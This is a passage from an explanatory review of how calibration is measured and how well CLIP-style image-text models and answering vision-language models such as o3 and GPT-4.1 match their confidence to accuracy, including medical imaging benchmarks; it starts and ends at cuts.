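Distance from calibration, which Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, avoids the jump. It is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving every score back to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is at most 0.001. The distance is never larger than the true calibration error, because moving each score to the accuracy at that score always calibrates the model.

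However, this distance does not measure how far confidence is from accuracy. In the first example of this section, with scores of 0.82 and 0.88, moving both to 0.85 makes the model calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.03. Yet only 78% of the answers scored 0.88 were right, a gap of 0.10. The distance is also hard to compute, since it requires a search over all the ways of changing the scores.

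Smooth ECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran in 2024, is easier to compute. As Berta and colleagues describe it, each answer has a residual, its correctness minus its confidence. The method spreads each residual over nearby confidence levels with a bell-shaped curve, so that residuals of opposite sign cancel if they are close together. It then adds up the absolute value of what remains:

$$\text{smooth ECE} = \int_0^1 \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} K_\sigma(t - c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\,\right| dt$$

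Here $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, $y_i$ is its correctness, and $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1. A wider curve causes more cancellation. The method finds the $\sigma$ that equals the resulting smooth ECE, so the user doesn't choose the width.

With unlimited data, the measures give very different values for the two examples:

| | Scores of 0.82 and 0.88 | Scores of 0.499 and 0.501 |
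|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.10 | 0.499 |
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0 | 0.499 |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0.10 | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.03 | at most 0.001 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE values depend on whether a bin boundary separates the two scores. Smooth ECE has no boundaries and changes gradually as the scores move, but it still depends on a rule for the smoothing width, which its inventors chose rather than the tester. It also doesn't remove sampling bias. In the comparison by Berta and colleagues, its median value was 1.43 times the true calibration error. With unlimited data, smoothing can only lower the value, so the excess must come from chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in the finite sample.

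The same smoothing produces a reliability diagram without bins. At each confidence level, the curve shows a weighted average of the correctness labels that gives the most weight to answers with nearby scores. For the scores of 0.82 and 0.88, a ten-bin diagram shows a single point on the diagonal. With the smoothing width that smooth ECE selects, about 0.05, the curve shows an accuracy of 0.88 at the lower score and 0.82 at the higher one. The true accuracies are 0.92 and 0.78, so the curve correctly shows underconfidence at the lower score and overconfidence at the higher one, but understates both. It also shows an accuracy at 0.85, although no answer has that score, so the diagram needs a plot of the score distribution beneath it, as a binned one does.

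## Calibration of models that match images to text

Published ECE values for CLIP and similar models range from about 3% to more than 30%. They depend on the model's training data, any later tuning and the test images.

### Why CLIP first looked well calibrated

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several families of image classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Only CLIP made zero-shot predictions, choosing among the category names without having trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The researchers found CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy". Several other recent classifiers were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks that Guo and colleagues had tested, so greater accuracy did not necessarily bring overconfidence.

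They computed ECE on 80% of the ImageNet validation set, about 40,000 photographs, in 100 equal-count bins. With 400 photographs per bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 1.8% if its confidence is near 0.7, and 0.9% if it is near 0.95. Chance could therefore affect the ranking of the best models but could not create differences of several percentage points.

### The effect of training data

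The earlier finding that CLIP is well calibrated depended on which CLIP models researchers tested. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. They point out that the earlier finding came mainly from models trained on WIT, OpenAI's own collection of images and captions. Models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION, a public collection, were much worse calibrated than the ImageNet classifiers. LAION models with similar accuracy could also differ in calibration.

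Later that year, the same researchers published results for more training sets in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024). The values are averages over ImageNet and related test sets, which include sketches, artworks and deliberately hard photographs. ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14 are image encoders, the part of the model that turns an image into an embedding.

| Image encoder | Training data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
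|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | WIT | 59% | 6% | 6% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61% | 13% | 5% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 64% | 13% | 5% |
| ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP-400M | 67% | 9% | 8% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L | 43% | 6% | 7% |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT | 72% | 6% | 5% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 68% | 17% | 6% |

With the smaller encoder, the WIT and LAION-400M models differ by only two percentage points in accuracy, but the LAION model's ECE is twice as high. Increasing LAION from 400 million pairs to 2 billion left ECE at 13%, so at this scale the source of the data affected calibration more than the quantity did. The CommonPool-L model has the lowest accuracy in the table and one of the lowest calibration errors. Filtering CommonPool-L with another CLIP model raised accuracy from 43% to 53%, but also raised ECE from 6% to 11%.

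The smaller version of SigLIP, which Google trained with a different objective, had an ECE of 8%, or 5% after temperature scaling. Tu and colleagues describe SigLIP as weak on calibration in one place and credit it with low calibration error in another, possibly because its ECE is slightly higher than the WIT model's before temperature scaling and slightly lower afterwards. ViTamin-L, the most accurate model in that comparison at 79%, had an ECE of 21%. If all of this error were overconfidence, the model's mean confidence would be 100%, so at least part of it is probably underconfidence.

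### How temperature scaling works

The fitted number in temperature scaling is called the temperature, $T$. It enters the softmax calculation as follows:

$$p_c(T) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score of caption $c$, which for CLIP is 100 times the similarity. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature brings them closer together, and a lower one pushes the top probability towards 1. The model's answers stay the same at any temperature.

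In the earlier example, "heron", "egret" and "stork" had raw scores of 28, 26 and 25, which gave "heron" a confidence of 0.84. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 gives 14, 13 and 12.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The answer is still "heron", but with less confidence.

To fit the temperature, the tester needs labelled images that the model did not train on and that are not in the test set. The best temperature is the one that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on these images:

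$$\text{NLL}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(T)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(T)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$. The penalty grows steeply as this probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

Suppose 100 held-out photographs all get scores of 28 for heron, 26 for egret and 25 for stork, and 63 show herons, 23 egrets and 14 storks. The negative log-likelihood is 1.05 at a temperature of 1, 0.90 at 2 and 0.95 at 4. The minimum is at about 2, where the probabilities match the frequencies. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces ECE from 21% to almost zero. Real photographs have many different patterns of scores, so one temperature is a compromise among them.

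ECE would be awkward to minimize when fitting the temperature, because it jumps whenever a score crosses a bin boundary. The negative log-likelihood changes smoothly and needs no bins. Guo and colleagues could find the temperature that minimizes it in about ten steps, which takes a fraction of a second. But a lower negative log-likelihood does not guarantee a lower ECE. On a set of news articles, temperature scaling raised their classifier's ECE from an already low 0.85% to 0.91%.

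More flexible corrections can do much worse than a single temperature. Matrix scaling replaces the temperature with a full linear transformation of the scores, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted it to 5,000 images for their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 16.53% to 25.49%, while a single temperature greatly reduced it. Matrix scaling would also restrict a matching model to one list of captions, because its parameters belong to particular classes, whereas a temperature can be applied to any list.

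### One temperature for many lists of captions

Users of zero-shot CLIP often have no labelled images for their own task, so they cannot fit a temperature to it. Levine and colleagues tried fitting one temperature per model on ImageNet, with the caption "a photo of" followed by the class name, and reusing it on other datasets with other captions. Their table gives ECE with ten bins, averaged over three test sets:

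| Image encoder | Training data | No scaling | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature fitted to each test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 4.69% | 3.06% | 1.66% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 3.88% | 2.69% | 0.80% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.34% | 2.22% | 0.91% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.65% | 2.96% | 0.98% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.68% | 1.36% | 0.72% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.17% | 2.38% | 0.85% |
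| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.67% | 2.47% | 0.88% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.69% | 7.60% | 2.61% |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 26.56% | 6.18% | 3.31% |

The reused temperature lowered the average error of all nine models, but using labelled images from the task itself lowered it further for every model. The two ResNet-50 models still had a larger error than most of the others had at the start. They had by far the smallest training sets, about 15 and 12 million pairs, but they also had a different type of image encoder, so the table cannot show whether the small training sets or the encoder caused their poor calibration.

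The method works because the best temperature for each model hardly changed between datasets with 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 classes. It was about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, and each combination of encoder and training data needs its own temperature. Both values are above 1, so these models were overconfident on balance. Correcting them is equivalent to replacing CLIP's multiplier of 100 with about 65 or 74.

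Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature on half of the ImageNet validation set, and it also improved the calibration of some models on the harder test sets they used. It cut the ECE of the smaller LAION-400M model from 13% to 5%, but made almost no difference to the WIT and MetaCLIP models with the same encoder, which were already better calibrated. Their conclusion that CLIP models are relatively easy to calibrate across different kinds of image therefore holds better for some training sets than for others. A fitted temperature can also fail on dark photographs, as a later section explains.

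In the two studies, ECE also depends strongly on the test images. The ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M has an ECE of 6.34% in one and 13% in the other.

### Fine-tuning on labelled images

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of a task. The two papers from 2024 contradict each other about its effect on calibration. In February, Tu and colleagues wrote that CLIP models tended to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error after fine-tuning on ImageNet. In October, Tu and colleagues wrote that accuracy and calibration error both rose on every test set.

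The October version is more credible. The February passage appears under a heading that describes a trade-off between calibration and classification, which makes sense only if calibration got worse. The October results for individual methods also include increases in error and no general decrease, so "lower" in the February text is probably a mistake. In both papers, however, some fine-tuned models were better calibrated than the zero-shot versions.

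A likely reason for the increase is that training can reduce the loss just by raising confidence, as Guo and colleagues suggested for ordinary classifiers.

The fine-tuning method also affects calibration. Tu and colleagues found that FLYP, which keeps CLIP's original objective of matching images with captions, increased calibration error. LP-FT, which trains a final layer before the rest of the network, and WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models, increased it slightly. Temperature scaling reversed the increase for LP-FT and WiSE-FT but left FLYP models overconfident. Methods that train only a small number of parameters, including CoOp and PromptSRC, kept the models well calibrated.

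### Prompt tuning and unseen classes

CoOp and PromptSRC are prompt tuning methods, which adapt the caption instead of the whole model. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors and trains them on labelled images, while the image and text encoders stay fixed. The same vectors come before every class name, so a user can still add new classes after training.

Tuning can worsen calibration on classes absent from the tuning set. It adjusts the learned parameters to widen the score gap between the right caption and the wrong ones. On classes in the tuning set, accuracy usually improves too, so the extra confidence may be justified. The same parameters can also widen the gaps between captions for unseen classes, where training never tested whether the higher-scoring caption is correct.

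Suppose neither "bittern" nor "stork" was in the tuning set. Before tuning, their scores differ by 1 on a certain kind of photograph, so the model gives the higher-scoring caption a confidence of 0.73, and that caption is right 73% of the time. After tuning, the scores differ by 3 and the confidence is 0.95. If the same caption still scores higher, accuracy is still 73%, and the model is now overconfident by 22 percentage points.

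Testing on the tuned classes would not reveal this problem. Temperature scaling on those classes would not fix it, because the best temperature for a model that is already calibrated on them is 1. The favourable results for CoOp and PromptSRC above come from ImageNet and variants that share its classes, so they are weak evidence about calibration on new classes. A direct test would be to tune the model on some of a dataset's classes and compute ECE separately on the rest.

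### Medical images

The most extensive recent evidence comes from *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 1,638 experiments on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. The experiments covered eight matching models: four versions of CLIP and four models trained on medical images and text. The standard set-up was CoOp with 16 labelled images per class, and ECE was computed with 20 bins.

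In all 12 combinations of model and image type, ECE was higher on images from new sources than on images from the same source as the tuning images. The average rose from 6.7% to 19.5%. For CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder on retinal photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 33% and ECE rose from 4.4% to 33.7%. For BioMedCLIP on X-rays, ECE rose only from 7.8% to 9.0%.

The low values from familiar sources should be read with some caution. With 1,000 test images spread evenly over ten of the 20 bins, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence near 0.7 would have an expected ECE of about 3.7%. Chance could therefore explain most of a 3% or 4% ECE on a dataset of that size, but not a 15% or 30% ECE.

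Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. MedCLIP was more accurate on X-rays from the new source than on those from the familiar one (79% against 66%), yet its ECE rose from 24% to 29%. If overconfidence alone caused that 29%, mean confidence would have to be 108% (79% plus 29%), which is impossible, so the model must be underconfident in at least some of its answers.

Sharifdeen and colleagues conclude that medical training generally improves calibration but does not guarantee it. On retinal photographs from familiar sources, three of the medical models had an ECE between 3.4% and 3.9%, while the versions of CLIP ranged from 3.9% to 5.8%. The fourth medical model, MedCLIP, had the highest ECE, at 6.7%. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs that differed only in random seed. The standard deviation of ECE across three such runs was 0.25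 percentage points for BioMedCLIP, 0.49 for one version of CLIP and 2.49 for MedCLIP.

They also ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on familiar images and again on images from other sources. Across 30 comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only seven methods, one comparison can detect only strong agreement, but the average of all 30 suggests that the best method on familiar images is no more likely than the others to be best on images from other sources. A hospital would need labelled images of its own patients to choose a method.

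The choice of prompt-tuning method made a large difference. These are averages over four sets of retinal photographs, with no separate calibration method:

| Prompt-tuning method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HiCroPL | 75.5% | 3.5% |
| CoOp | 69.2% | 4.4% |
| KgCoOp | 68.1% | 4.8% |
| MaPLe | 69.3% | 5.4% |
| PromptSRC | 72.0% | 11.5% |
| ProGrad | 66.3% | 23.1% |

HiCroPL has both the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error on these images, and ProGrad is worst on both, although Sharifdeen and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between accuracy and calibration. PromptSRC, which kept CLIP well calibrated on ImageNet, does badly on these images, with 12% accuracy and 53% ECE on one set of tissue slides. Nearly all of that error must be overconfidence, because a model with such low accuracy can be only slightly underconfident.

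Caption wording matters more on retinal photographs than it did on ImageNet. On ImageNet, Tu and colleagues found that the WIT-trained ViT-B/16 model had an ECE between 5% and 7% whether they used one caption template, 80 templates or captions written by a language model. When Sharifdeen and colleagues started MaPLe from seven templates on retinal photographs, "a photo of a" gave the most stable ECE across datasets, while "The DR level is" (DR is diabetic retinopathy) gave widely varying results.

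Their proposal addresses underconfidence, which they found in most of the models. In these models, the correct class often scored only slightly higher than the others. They added a term to the training loss that rewards a larger average difference between the correct class and the rest, and penalizes variation in that difference. On familiar sources, this gave the lowest ECE in 10 of the 12 combinations. In the other two, both on tissue slides, the models already tended to be overconfident, and the new term increased ECE from 7.0% to 9.9% and from 6.2% to 8.6%. On images from other sources, the average ECE over all 12 combinations was 18.6% with the term and 19.5% without it.

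## Calibration of models that write answers

Most answering models that researchers have tested state high confidence whether they are right or wrong, so their ECE depends mainly on how often they are wrong. On hard visual questions, it is commonly between 25% and 60%, higher than for most matching models. OpenAI's o3 is the clearest exception.

### Stated confidence in ten models

Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of stated confidence, with main results for ten models. They used the step-by-step prompt described earlier and computed ECE with ten bins. Five of the models, including GPT-4.1, are ordinary instruction-following models. Three others (o1, Skywork-R1V2 and Kimi-VL-Thinking) have extra training in reasoning with text. The remaining two, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can also use images in their reasoning.

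The table gives results for two of the tasks. MMMU-Pro has ten-option questions about images from many academic subjects, and MathVision has maths problems with diagrams. A model's mean confidence is at most the sum of its accuracy and ECE.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | MathVision accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
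| o3 | 73.7% | 4.7% | 78.4% | 56.0% | 11.1% | 67.1% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 17.4% | 86.1% | 52.4% | 32.7% | 85.1% |
| o1 | 70.4% | 24.5% | 94.9% | 51.0% | 44.7% | 95.7% |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 55.2% | 31.2% | 86.4% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 82.3% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 45.2% | 43.3% | 88.5% | 30.5% | 59.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 32.1% | 97.1% | 43.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% |
| InternVL3 78B | 55.1% | 38.7% | 93.8% | 34.2% | 61.7% | 95.9% |
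| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 39.2% | 93.0% | 40.8% | 58.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 49.6% | 88.3% | 24.9% | 66.0% | 90.9% |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | 38.7% | 49.2% | 87.9% | 28.3% | 61.2% | 89.5% |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, this upper limit equals its mean confidence. For GPT-4.1 the limit is 97.1% on MMMU-Pro, 96.5% on MathVision and 96.4% on MathVista, another set of visual maths problems. The calibration curves for MathVision show that most models are overconfident in many bins, so the limit there is probably close to the actual mean confidence. If the same is true of the other two tasks, GPT-4.1 was about equally confident on all three, and its ECE was 21 points higher on MathVision than on MMMU-Pro because its accuracy was 22 points lower.

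The same arithmetic weakens Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that training in text reasoning slightly improves calibration, which they based partly on o1 having a lower ECE than GPT-4.1. On MathVision, o1's ECE was 8.8 points lower, but its accuracy was also 8 points higher, and the two models' confidence limits are within a point of each other. The difference in ECE may therefore be due only to o1's higher accuracy.

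o3's confidence changed with difficulty. Its mean confidence was at least 69.0% on MMMU-Pro (accuracy minus ECE) and at most 50.9% on the hardest part of VideoMMMU, a set of questions about educational videos (accuracy plus ECE). These limits hold whether o3 was overconfident or underconfident, so its mean confidence was at least 18 points lower on the harder questions. GPT-4.1 and o3 had almost the same accuracy on those questions, 40.8% and 41.7%, so accuracy cannot explain why GPT-4.1's ECE was 54.9% and o3's was 9.2%.

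o4-mini falls between o3 and the rest. It had one of the two lowest ECEs on every task, but on MathVista its 38.8% was only three points below the figure for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

The upper limit on mean confidence may not apply to Visual SimpleQA, a set of factual questions about pictures, because ECE covers only the questions a model attempted, while accuracy may cover all of them. The limit for Qwen2.5-VL 7B is 57% on this set, compared with 86% to 91% on the other tasks.

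### The same problem as an image and as text

IsoBench, another benchmark in the study, presents the same problem in two forms. For example, a model sees a mathematical function either as a graph or as an equation. ECE was usually much higher with the image:

| Model | Mathematics, image | Mathematics, text | All tasks, image | All tasks, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 0.7% | 21.6% | 13.1% |
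| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 35.3% | 0.8% | 43.1% | 20.0% |
| o1 | 18.7% | 0.7% | 26.5% | 10.9% |
| o4-mini | 5.4% | 2.5% | 11.0% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 8.1% |

A model that is always about 98% confident would have an ECE below 1% on the text version if the problems were easy enough, so the low ECE doesn't show that a model can tell which of its answers are right. Xuan and colleagues note that the text versions of the maths problems were relatively easy. Given images, Qwen2.5-VL 72B solved 60.3% of the problems, and its mean confidence was probably about 96%. Its two ECEs most likely differ because it made many more mistakes when it had to read a graph, and its confidence did not fall to match.

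Across ten models and four subject areas, ECE was higher with images than with text in 35 of 40 comparisons. The exceptions were o3 in science and algorithms, o4-mini in science and games, and Kimi-VL-Instruct in algorithms. Some of these differences were tiny. For example, o4-mini's ECE in science was 2.2% with images and 2.6% with text. In games, most models were poorly calibrated with both images and text. GPT-4.1's ECE was 52.0% with images and 46.0% with text. On one kind of game puzzle, every leading model got less than 10% right, and only o3 was moderately calibrated.

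Accuracy and calibration also got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini, when models received MMMU-Pro questions as images of text. The instruction-following models had ECEs above 40% in this setting.

The proposed remedy, in which the model first describes the image and rates that description, helped a little. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B on IsoBench images, ECE fell from 43.1% to 36.5% while accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, so about half of the drop in ECE may come from better answers rather than more cautious confidence estimates.

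### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found in *The Cost of Reasoning* that reasoning made many confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when it raised accuracy. This contrasts with the results for o3, which might suggest that more reasoning makes confidence more trustworthy.

They ran four open models on four datasets, with and without a prompt to reason first. The models were Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The datasets were MMMU-Pro with questions inside the images, MathVista, general-knowledge questions about photographs (OK-VQA), and photographs of pet breeds. They computed ECE for three sources of confidence. Averaging their figures over the 16 pairs of model and dataset gives:

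| Source of confidence | Mean ECE without reasoning | Mean ECE with reasoning | Pairs in which ECE fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the answer's token probabilities | 24.5% | 32.2% | 3 of 16 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked about its own answer | 34.1% | 32.7% | 10 of 16 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 33.7% | 23.6% | 16 of 16 |

Token probability is less reliable as a confidence score when the model reasons before answering. As with option letters, the reasoning has usually named the answer already, so the probability measures how well the answer fits the reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 38.1% to 46.0%, but it also raised the upper limit on the model's mean confidence from 86.6% to 98.5%.

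Welch and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the reasoning. They took 3,900 replies to OK-VQA questions in which the reasoning contained the final answer, masked every mention of that answer, and recomputed the answer's probability. They evaluated these probabilities with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one and 0 if the ranking is no better than random. The ratio was 0.14 with the full reasoning and 0.48 with the answer masked, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence for the explanation on OK-VQA. On MathVista, masking the answer also helped, but masking random tokens made the results much worse, so the edits may have disrupted the calculation.

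Agreement among samples improved calibration in every pair, though not always by lowering confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, ECE fell from 24.2% to 13.5% while accuracy rose from 64.1% to 73.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence only fell from 88% to 87%. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy rose and the upper limit on mean confidence fell, each by about ten points. The method uses many tokens when models reason at length. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason, generated about 1,900 tokens of reasoning per MMMU-Pro question, so ten samples take about 19,000.

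These findings do not contradict the results for o3 and o4-mini. Xuan and colleagues asked every model to reason, so their main comparison, which is between different models, cannot isolate the effect of reasoning on any one model. They also used a written percentage, which Welch and colleagues did not test. The closest measure that Welch and colleagues did test is the probability of "yes", and its ECE fell with reasoning in all eight pairs on MMMU-Pro and MathVista. In that condition, the model also reasoned about whether its answer was right before giving its verdict.

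The choice of metric also explains some of the apparent conflict. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 80.3% of questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version without reasoning. ECE for token probability improved from 21.4% to 18.9%, but the prediction rejection ratio worsened from 0.43 to 0.01. The Thinking model's mean confidence was probably about 99%, so its ECE was close to its error rate, and its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

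The MathVista figures from 2025 may also be unreliable. In that study, all ten models scored between 42.6% and 50.0% on MathVista, although their accuracies on MathVision ranged from 24.9% to 56.0%. InternVL3 78B scored 47.1% on MathVista, while Welch and colleagues measured about 63% for the much smaller 9B version. The two teams may have used different questions or grading rules. If the grading in the earlier study rejected correct answers, it overstated the MathVista ECEs of overconfident models.

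It is still unknown why o3 did so well. Xuan and colleagues credit reasoning with images, but they evaluated only two models that do this. Both are from OpenAI, which has not published enough detail about them to test that explanation.

### Medical questions

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether step-by-step reasoning improves the calibration of stated percentages, using questions about X-rays, scans and other medical images. Reasoning improved calibration little or not at all, and it multiplied the tokens per answer by 20 to 50 when the prompt asked only for an answer. Of the prompts for stated confidence, only those that asked for several candidate answers helped, and only slightly. On open-ended questions, they reduced the average ECE of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 41.9% to 35.6%.

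To study model size, the researchers measured confidence by agreement among 20 sampled answers. All eight models were overconfident:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 20.4% |
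| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 23.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 28.5% |

Accuracy and mean confidence both rose by about nine points from the smallest Qwen3-VL model to the largest, so ECE hardly changed. In 15 comparisons between neighbouring model sizes, the larger model had lower calibration error with equal-count bins in eight and higher in seven. Larger InternVL3 models were not reliably more accurate either.

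Using labelled answers to correct the models' confidence reduced calibration error far more than better prompts did. The researchers used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps confidence to the probability of being right. For stated confidence, it cut the average ECE of the 7B and 8B models from 24.3% to 3.8% on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, and from 41.9% to 4.2% on open-ended ones. They fitted the curve on four-fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest, so these figures apply only to new questions from the same benchmarks and not to data from a new hospital.

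The improvement looks smaller when measured with equal-count bins, which gave an error of about 10% after the same correction. This is probably because equal-count bins split up answers with the same stated percentage.

A curve that always rises cannot change the order of the answers, so Platt scaling leaves a confident mistake above a less confident right answer. To change the order, Byun and colleagues added a second signal, a score for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination, meaning that it does not rest on the image. They sampled ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, and computed the score from how the meanings were distributed in each set. The corrected confidence is

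$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a c + b h + d)}}$$

where $c$ is the original confidence, $h$ is the hallucination score, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fitted to labelled answers. In every fit, a higher hallucination score lowered the corrected confidence.

AUROC measured the ordering. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On open-ended questions, the extra signal raised the AUROC of stated confidence by an average of 0.10 across the eight models, and from 0.61 to 0.74 for InternVL3-8B. Calibration error was about the same as with ordinary Platt scaling. Most of the benefit needed only 10 to 25 labelled examples, and using more than 100 to 200 added little. On closed questions the results were inconsistent, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell slightly for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

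The problem with stated confidence is even clearer on brain scans. In *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) tested six models on 4,102 images, nearly all single slices from the brain scans of 250 people. They asked the models which scanning sequence and viewing plane each image showed, whether it showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible, and if so, on which side. The correct answers came from scan records and experts' tumour outlines.

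| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong | Wrong with confidence of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 30.7% | 96.8% | 33.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 38.1% | 94.9% | 42.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 36.1% | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 27.2% | 81.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 40.4% | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 36.1% | 84.4% | 35.7% |

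The last column is a share of all answers, and Gemma-4-12B was wrong on 33.0% of its answers, so practically every mistake it made came with a confidence of at least 80%. Its accuracy and ECE imply that its mean confidence over all answers was at most 97.7%. Since the mean was 96.8% on wrong answers, it was at most about 98% on right ones. Gemma-4-12B, the most accurate model, therefore stated almost the same confidence on average whether it was right or wrong. By the same calculation, the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers was at most about six percentage points for each of the six models.

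MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma-3-4B, had an ECE 2.3 points lower than the original and accuracy 4 points higher, so the medical training did not lower its confidence. It was better at detecting tumours but worse at telling brain scans from other images.

These ECEs depend heavily on the mixture of questions. No model did much better than chance at identifying which side a tumour was on, while five of the six were good at recognising a brain. A test with more questions about the side of the tumour would have given the same models a higher ECE. The task is artificial, because the models were given one slice and a radiologist would have the whole scan. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues make no claim about clinical diagnosis.

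### Stated confidence and token probability on the same answers

Neither token probability nor stated confidence is reliably better calibrated than the other. In the two cases from Dang and colleagues described earlier, each had the lower ECE once.

Stated confidence and mean token probability can also have similar ECEs but differ greatly in how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) recorded both for the same answers from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model. The model had to identify the food in 100 photographs, and in altered copies of them, from four options each. In most conditions, ECE was roughly between 2% and 12% for both measures. On the original photographs, AUROC, which measures how well they separate correct from incorrect answers, was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for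 mean token probability.

That comparison is much weaker than it looks because the model got 99 of the 100 original photographs right, so both AUROCs depend on where a single mistake fell in the ranking. Four of the altered sets are more informative, with 7 to 13 mistakes each. In those, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.69 for stated confidence and between 0.91 and 0.96 for token probability. The four results agree, but all four sets come from the same 100 photographs.

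The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt, which included worked examples, may have caused some of this uniformity. A second small model, SmolVLM, gave a readable percentage in only one of five trials with the best prompt. The paper supports using token probability for small models that answer without reasoning, but it does not show that larger models have the same problem.

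A tester with access to both sources could combine them by using token probability as the second signal in the formula above. Byun and colleagues did something similar on closed questions, replacing the hallucination score with the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". This raised AUROC by 0.15 for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 0.06 for InternVL3-8B, so token scores were the more useful second signal on these questions. Showing that stated confidence adds anything to them would require comparing the combination with the token scores alone.

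### Current frontier models

Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 comparison, and published calibration figures for the newer ones are scarce. The most regular source is Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark by Phan and colleagues in which some questions include images. Scale Labs, which publishes the results, computes a root-mean-square calibration error from stated confidence. With the same bins, this error is never smaller than ECE, so adding it to accuracy still gives an upper limit on mean confidence. These are some of the results as of 1 May 2026:

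| Model | Accuracy | Root-mean-square calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
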